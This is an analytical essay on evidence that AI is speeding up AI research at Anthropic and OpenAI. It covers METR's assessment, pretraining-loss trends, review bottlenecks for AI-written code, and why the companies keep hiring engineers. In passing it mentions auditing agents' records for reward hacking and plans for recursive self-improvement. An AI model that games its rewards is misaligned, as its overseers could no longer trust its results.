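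Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. The private version added that a factor above two was plausible. METR read both versions and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

The difference between "about two" and "less than two" matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safety measures to what its models can do. The policy has a threshold for progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if automation plausibly explains the increase (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR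 agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

The tests that might show how much AI research AI can do are becoming less useful. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently, because its best tests of this ability had saturated. METR has the same problem with public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

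### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's progress from the inside from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

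The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR's data included unreleased models, which it could date by when most employees got access. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

This figure depends on the analysis and falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, making the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison misleading.

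METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported this as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Models could be improving more slowly at research without a clear measure of success, where they did worst in the tests of taste.

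METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, which is different from saying that AI does 80% of the research. If the rate of progress doubled from 1 to 2 and the causes simply add up, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. Without the additional help from AI, the rate would be 1.2, so that help makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Readers can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions, including that nothing obvious would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential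 RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

### Another explanation for the acceleration

In a comment on METR's assessment, posted in the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the writer nostalgebraist suggested a different cause. In 2024, the best models on the Epoch index began to improve about twice as fast. The change came from OpenAI, which had started using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. If each company sped up once, Anthropic may just have benefited later than OpenAI from reasoning training, with coding agents contributing little.

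Evidence from Epoch AI is consistent with this account. Three of Epoch's four measures of AI progress show an acceleration. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast.

METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. They disagree about why progress has remained fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the reason, but a lasting benefit from reasoning training and help from AI agents would have the same effect on benchmark scores. METR's unpublished evidence may distinguish between them, though METR says much of it could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

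One can also ask how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to double the company's progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, divides progress into growth in training compute and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, better methods must supply the remaining 1.5 of a total of 2, three times as much as before:

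$$\frac{2 - 0.5}{0.5} = 3.$$

Finding better methods takes both researchers and compute for experiments. If they matter equally and the supply of compute doesn't change, making discoveries three times as fast requires $3^2 = 9$ times as much labour. Cotra estimates that it requires four to nine times as much, then raises the estimate to about ten because each discovery makes the next harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain.

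This is far above Kwa's 2.5 for the spring. Researchers may have sped up a great deal by the autumn, when they had stronger models, and Kwa's figure covers only help with coding. But the formulas for research speed also differ, and under the one Kwa cites, a 3.5-fold gain in labour is enough to double it. The staff's own estimate can't settle the matter, because such estimates have been unreliable. If the true gain is closer to three than to ten, then on Cotra's assumptions AI is not the main cause of a doubling in research speed.

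### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, all measured on the same held-out text from its own codebase. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who hopes that companies will base shared safety standards on such figures. He also expects AI to contribute to a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027.

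At METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity ($e^L$) therefore went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14% a year:

$$1 - e^{-0.022} \approx 0.02, \qquad 1 - e^{-0.156} \approx 0.14.$$

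The steeper line covers less than a year of models, and the chart doesn't show what caused the change. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that ordinary human work could explain it. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. The model that appeared around March 2026 would have benefited from two years of accumulated research at once, and the next models would have benefited from computing power that OpenAI had not yet been able to use. The argument relies partly on guesses about which model is which, but it fits the date of the change.

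Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, its later reasoning model. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December and listed drawbacks of using loss to set limits on AI development.

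Loss can also drop suddenly with little change in benchmark scores. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices show no change in trend to match OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use a long output, such as many steps of reasoning. The sevenfold change is therefore not reliable evidence of a sevenfold acceleration in AI progress.

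### Which dimensions the evidence covers

The evidence from inside the companies is uneven across the five dimensions.

| Evidence | What it measures | Dimensions it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% of merged code | Share of work | Mainly control code |
| Eight times as much code per engineer | Output per person | Mainly control code |
| 52-fold speedup in Anthropic's test | Ability on a fixed task | Training code |
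| Benchmark scores rising 1.9 times as fast | Speed of progress | All five together, plus compute |
| Loss falling 7.1 times as fast | Speed of progress in pretraining | All except the objectives used after pretraining, plus compute |

Even for code, the figures are less specific than they seem. Anthropic's codebase includes the software behind its products, so a fix to the Claude website counts the same as a change to a training run. Code also implements choices about data, objectives and architecture. If a researcher decides to double the share of mathematics in the training data and Claude writes the ten lines that do it, all of that code counts as Claude's even though the researcher made the decision.

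The measures of progress have the opposite weakness, because they include every dimension but do not separate them. A lower pretraining loss could come from better data, a better architecture, a better optimiser or a longer run, and either people or AI could have found the improvement. Little public evidence shows how often AI proposes the data mixtures, rewards or architectures that the leading companies use, or how often people accept its proposals. METR did see separate figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning, and for the compute Anthropic spent on each. Such figures could help show where the gains came from, but competitors would want them too.

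## Why AI companies still employ many engineers

Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept hiring engineers, even though Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026.

### How many people they employ

The two companies report staff numbers only sporadically, and Epoch AI warns that a count published one day may be months old. The firmest figures come from the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) summarises. Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report on OpenAI's hiring plans. The Information, a technology news site, has published counts for both companies, including Anthropic's by Palazzolo and OpenAI's by Palazzolo and by Palazzolo and Muppidi. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, gives its own estimates in Revelio Labs' *How many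 employees does Anthropic have?* and *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?*

| Company | Date | Employees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Late 2023 | 300 | The Information |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | About 940 | Prospectus, in EconoTimes |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Around 3,000 | Palazzolo |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | 4,747 | Revelio Labs |
| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | About 5,300 | Prospectus, in EconoTimes |
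| OpenAI | Late 2023 | 770 | The Information |
| OpenAI | November 2025 | More than 3,000 | Palazzolo and Muppidi |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | About 4,500 | Fortune |
| OpenAI | June 2026 | 10,021 | Revelio Labs |
| OpenAI | July 2026 | Roughly 4,500 | Palazzolo |

Anthropic grew 5.6-fold in 21 months, or about 2.7-fold a year, by its own figures. OpenAI's size is less certain, since one estimate for mid-2026 is more than twice the other. The July figure may be out of date, because it is the same as the March figure, and OpenAI reportedly planned in March to reach about 8,000 people during 2026. Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose total headcount is a poor guide to how many people build its models.

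None of these counts separates engineers and researchers from other staff. Fortune reported that most of OpenAI's new hires would work in product development, engineering, research and sales, but gave no breakdown.

Job postings have also increased. Revelio Labs counts 954 active postings at Anthropic in 2026, up 95% on 2025, and 1,649 at OpenAI, up 105%. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a small job-board tracker, found 749 open roles at OpenAI on 21 August 2026. The ten open longest were all for engineers or researchers, but some of those adverts were about three years old, so they may be standing invitations to apply rather than single vacancies.

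### The argument for a smaller staff

The argument that these companies should need fewer engineers has four premises:

1. AI writes most of the code.
2. Writing code is most of an engineer's work.
3. The amount of work the company wants done is fixed.
4. AI's output needs little checking by people.

If all four were true, a company could cut most of its engineers. Suppose 100 engineers do nothing but write code, and AI makes them 10 times as fast. If the company wants no more code than before and nobody has to check the code, 10 engineers are enough.

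AI writes most of the code at Anthropic, and the figure of 80% may be too low, because the lines that the company doesn't attribute to Claude include automatically generated code that no person typed. One Anthropic employee reported not having written any code for about five months while still employed there, so the job must involve other work.

### Writing code is only part of the job

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automated AI research with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reported the workshop's findings and listed the typical tasks of the two main technical roles.

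Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, find bugs, make programs more efficient, build simulated environments and collect data. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results, decide which ideas to pursue and divide up the computing power. The two roles overlap. A company also needs people to raise money, hire staff, and obtain and manage hardware.

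Amdahl's law, which limited how much a faster routine could shorten a training run, also applies to an engineer's week. If coding takes up a share $p$ of the time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the work as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Take an engineer who spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding. If coding becomes 10 times as fast, those 20 hours shrink to 2, and a week's work takes 22 hours instead of 40. The engineer is then about 1.8 times as fast overall:

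$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/10} \approx 1.8.$$

Even if coding took no time, the engineer would be only twice as fast as before AI sped up coding. Coding now takes 9% of the engineer's working time, and other tasks take the rest.

How much faster AI makes an engineer depends on how much of the job it speeds up. The eight researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 said coding and debugging took a lot of their time. If AI made 80% of an engineer's work ten times as fast, the engineer would be 3.6 times as fast overall, compared with about 1.8 times if it sped up only half the work.

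AI also helps with the rest of the job. Claude has traced crashes in training jobs, and an employee of an AI company told the CSET workshop that they had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than one person could have built. If coding became 10 times as fast and everything else twice as fast, the engineer in the example would be 3.3 times as fast.

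Amdahl's law therefore limits how many engineers a company can cut, but it doesn't explain why the staff has grown. If 100 engineers become 1.8 times as fast, the company needs only 55 of them to do the same amount of work. It would need more than 100 only if it wanted more work done.

### Companies want more work done

If output per engineer grows by a factor of $A$ and the amount of work wanted grows by a factor of $D$, the number of engineers changes from $N$ to

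$$N' = N \times \frac{D}{A}.$$

The table applies this to a company that starts with 100 engineers.

| Growth in output per engineer | Growth in work wanted | Engineers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | None | 50 |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 150 |
| None | 3-fold | 300 |
| 8-fold | 3-fold | 38 |

When output per engineer doubles and the amount of work wanted triples, a staff of 100 grows to 150. Without AI, the company would have needed 300 engineers, so AI has replaced a lot of labour even though the staff grew. A growing headcount is therefore no evidence that AI isn't doing engineers' work. The staff would shrink if output per engineer grew faster than the amount of work wanted, as in the last row.

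The amount of work wanted may itself depend on how cheap the work is. If engineers produce $A$ times as much for the same pay, each piece of work costs $1/A$ as much in labour. Economists describe the response to lower costs with an elasticity $\varepsilon$, so that $D = A^{\varepsilon}$ and

$$\frac{N'}{N} = A^{\varepsilon - 1}.$$

When output per engineer rises, the staff grows if the elasticity of demand for engineering work, $\varepsilon$, is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. If output per engineer doubles and the company wants three times as much work, $\varepsilon$ is about 1.6. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.5, the same doubling would cut the staff from 100 to 71.

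Judging by its figures, Anthropic wants far more code than it used to. The typical engineer merged eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and total staff had grown by a factor of 3 to 5 since the end of 2024, depending on the estimate. If engineers were still the same share of staff, the company was merging roughly 25 to 40 times as much code in total. Not all of that code is useful, but the company clearly didn't use faster coding to write the same amount with fewer people.

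Some of the extra work is work nobody would have done before, such as Claude's 800 error fixes. Anthropic also describes an explosion of new ideas, tools and simulations, far more than its staff can pursue. When a company has a long list of worthwhile projects, an engineer who finishes one sooner can move on to the next.

Business growth also increases the demand for engineers. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times that of the first half of 2025. Its personnel costs rose almost sixfold to $3.2 billion, but fell from about 46% of revenue to 19%. According to EconoTimes, its revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in the year to September 2026. At the earlier ratio, the same revenue would have required about 25,000 employees instead of 5,300.

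Anthropic has hired quickly, but its revenue has grown faster, so it now employs fewer people per dollar of revenue. AI tools don't explain all of this change, because serving more customers with an existing model mostly takes more computing power.

The new work may also be of a different kind. Toner and colleagues describe one possible future, an "expanding pie", in which AI takes over some research tasks but further progress keeps requiring new contributions that AI can't yet make. Searching agents' records for reward hacking could be an example, since hardly anyone needed to do that before agents ran their own experiments.

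### Someone has to check the code

Before merging a change, software teams usually have someone other than its author read it. This becomes harder as the amount of code grows. Suppose an engineer used to spend four hours a week reviewing colleagues' work. If everyone now produces eight times as much code and reviewers read at the same speed, reviewing takes 32 hours, which is most of a working week.

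Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code at the company has grown. It expects engineers to stop writing code once Claude writes it as well as they do, and to review Claude's code instead. If they can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, they will limit the pace of AI development.

How much checking the code needs depends on its quality, which has improved. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though not all agreed. Over the past year, they have also corrected or taken over from Claude less and less often. These employees may favour their own company's model, but they also have to maintain any bad code it writes.

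AI can do some of the reviewing too. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change for bugs, security flaws and other defects before the change can be merged. The company tested the reviewer on the changes behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website, and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs before they reached users.

This is a real improvement, because some very good engineers had missed those bugs. If 30 bugs would otherwise reach users, catching a third of them leaves 20. But the analysis included only bugs that people had missed, so it can't show how many of the bugs that people do catch would get past Claude. A company would need to know that before removing the human reviewer.

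Even if Claude catches a third of the bugs, a careful reviewer still has to read every change, because nobody knows in advance which ones contain the rest. The one-third figure also leaves out false alarms, which take time to investigate. And when Claude both writes and reviews the code, it could miss a bug for the same reason it introduced it.

Companies may respond by reviewing less. Toner and colleagues expect automated research to produce less that people can read and to leave less time for reading it, partly because of competition to move fast. Review would then delay the work less, but only because the company had accepted more risk. An engineer's departure would therefore be poor evidence that the AI no longer needed checking.

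### Products, customers and hardware

Much of the staff doesn't work on new models. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic at least $1 million a year, and 250 pay at least $10 million. These customers need sales staff, help with installation, reliable service and support when something breaks. An engineer who connects Claude to a bank's records, for example, does useful work that has little to do with whether AI can improve its own training.

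Engineers also handle problems that customers cause. Anthropic said that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from use that broke its policies or terms of service. Some outside experts think much of this use was distillation, which means querying a model an enormous number of times to train another model on its answers. Companies need engineers to detect distillation and to keep their systems secure.

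AI-written code can also create new infrastructure work. GitHub, the site that hosts much of the world's software, recorded about a billion code changes in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year, and was working hard to add capacity. FirstIn found that the roles open longest at OpenAI include jobs in data infrastructure, application security and power management.

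Headcount growth is weaker evidence about research than it first appears if most of the new employees work on sales, support and products. A company could triple in size while the group that trains its models stayed the same size, and the public totals can't rule this out.

### Computing power is scarce

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, 2.8 times what it spent on personnel. It has also committed to future purchases, which Fried puts at $637 billion and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts at roughly $800 billion. The contracts include minimum payments, so the company pays for capacity even if it doesn't use it.

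When computing power costs this much, using it slightly more efficiently can pay for a lot of staff. AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Saving 1% of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing over those six months would have been worth about $89 million, enough to pay for 85 to 135 employees at the company's average personnel cost, depending on how many it had at the time. The $8.9 billion covers serving customers as well as research, but savings on either can pay for staff.

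Choosing experiments well matters even more when a company can run only a few of them. Suppose it has enough computing power for 100 large experiments a year, and 10 of them lead to an improvement. A researcher whose choices raise that number to 12 has added as much as 20 more experiments would. AI has made it quicker to write the code for an experiment, but that doesn't provide more chips to run it on. Since models still did poorly at choosing between research proposals, companies have a reason to pay people who do it well.

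Scarce computing power explains high pay better than it explains a large staff. If 100 researchers share enough computing power for 100 large experiments, each can run one. With 200 researchers, there is only half an experiment for each, and the extra ideas help only if they are better than the ones they displace. A company short of chips might therefore prefer a small number of excellent researchers. This reasoning doesn't apply to engineers who get more computation out of the same chips, because they relieve the shortage.

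### Why the staff may still shrink

Another possible explanation is that AI companies already need fewer engineers than they employ and haven't adjusted yet. Hiring takes months, so headcounts reflect decisions managers made when engineers had older tools. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks nearly tripled in the six months to May 2026. A manager who planned a team at the start of that period could easily have asked for more people than the team needed by the end.

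Anthropic is also under little financial pressure to cut jobs. It had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, about 40 times its personnel costs for the previous six months. An extra engineer costs little compared with falling behind a competitor, so a company in this position might keep people even if AI could do most of their work.

Toner and colleagues warn that hiring patterns may lag behind the automation of research. If AI takes over research quickly, it could sideline human employees before the company stops hiring or lays anyone off. A research engineer can keep the title while making fewer and fewer of the decisions.

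OpenAI has announced that it aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic has also written that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of one with 1,000, because each employee can direct many agents.

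These statements deserve some weight because the people making them can see unreleased models and are spending heavily on the plan. But a company can set a goal without expecting to meet it, and it writes a prospectus to attract investors. Anthropic could also become as efficient as it describes without shrinking. If 5,300 people can do what once took 53,000, the company may choose to do ten times as much work.

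Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would expect the economy as a whole to adjust more slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They accept that AI is transformative and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones.

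Their view is compatible with two explanations for the hiring. Companies may still be learning to reorganise their work around agents, in which case the engineers' jobs are left over from the old arrangement and temporary. Or the reorganisation may itself create lasting jobs in setting goals, checking results and deciding who is responsible for them. AI companies should adapt sooner than most, because they understand the models well and have a strong incentive to use them. They still employ many people, which suggests that the changes are hard even for them, or that the people are still worth their pay.

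### What hiring data could show

Total headcount can't distinguish between these explanations, because it could rise under nearly all of them. Figures by role, seniority and team would be more useful, especially alongside vacancies and departures.

| Explanation | What the data should show if it is important |
|---|---|
| Coding is only part of the job | Fewer vacancies for routine programming, more for designing systems and running experiments |
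| Companies want more work done | Engineering teams grow while there is a backlog of projects, and stop growing when it runs out |
| Human review is the bottleneck | More experienced engineers who can judge code, with less hiring after automated review improves |
| Staff serve products and customers | Growth mainly in sales, support, security and product teams |
| Computing power is scarce | Higher pay for the best researchers, and more engineers working on efficiency |
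| Staffing lags behind AI | Vacancies fall first, then headcount, even though revenue and the amount of work keep growing |

Job postings doubled in 2026, which is weak evidence against the idea that employment is lagging behind automation and will soon fall. A company that planned to shrink would normally stop advertising first. However, the postings cover every kind of job, and a single advert can stay up for years.

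Changes in the mix of jobs would be more informative. Toner and colleagues suggest that a company that laid off junior research engineers while hiring research scientists might expect AI to take over the engineering soon but not the research. One would still have to rule out ordinary reasons, such as a cancelled product or a fall in revenue. Engineering cuts while the business was growing quickly would be much harder to explain without AI.

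Even good data might not settle the argument, because each side can explain away evidence against it. Someone who expects full automation can attribute continued hiring to companies being slow to adjust, and someone who doubts it can attribute layoffs to earlier overhiring. It would help if both sides said in advance how long the adjustment could take. If companies were still expanding their engineering teams several years after AI could do nearly all of an engineer's work, slow adjustment would no longer be a plausible explanation.

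How companies use their computing power might reveal the automation of research sooner than hiring does. Toner and colleagues propose comparing how much goes to experiments designed mainly by people with how much goes to those designed mainly by AI. A company can keep unneeded engineers at modest cost, but chips are scarce, so giving thousands of them to an AI agent means turning down someone else's experiment.
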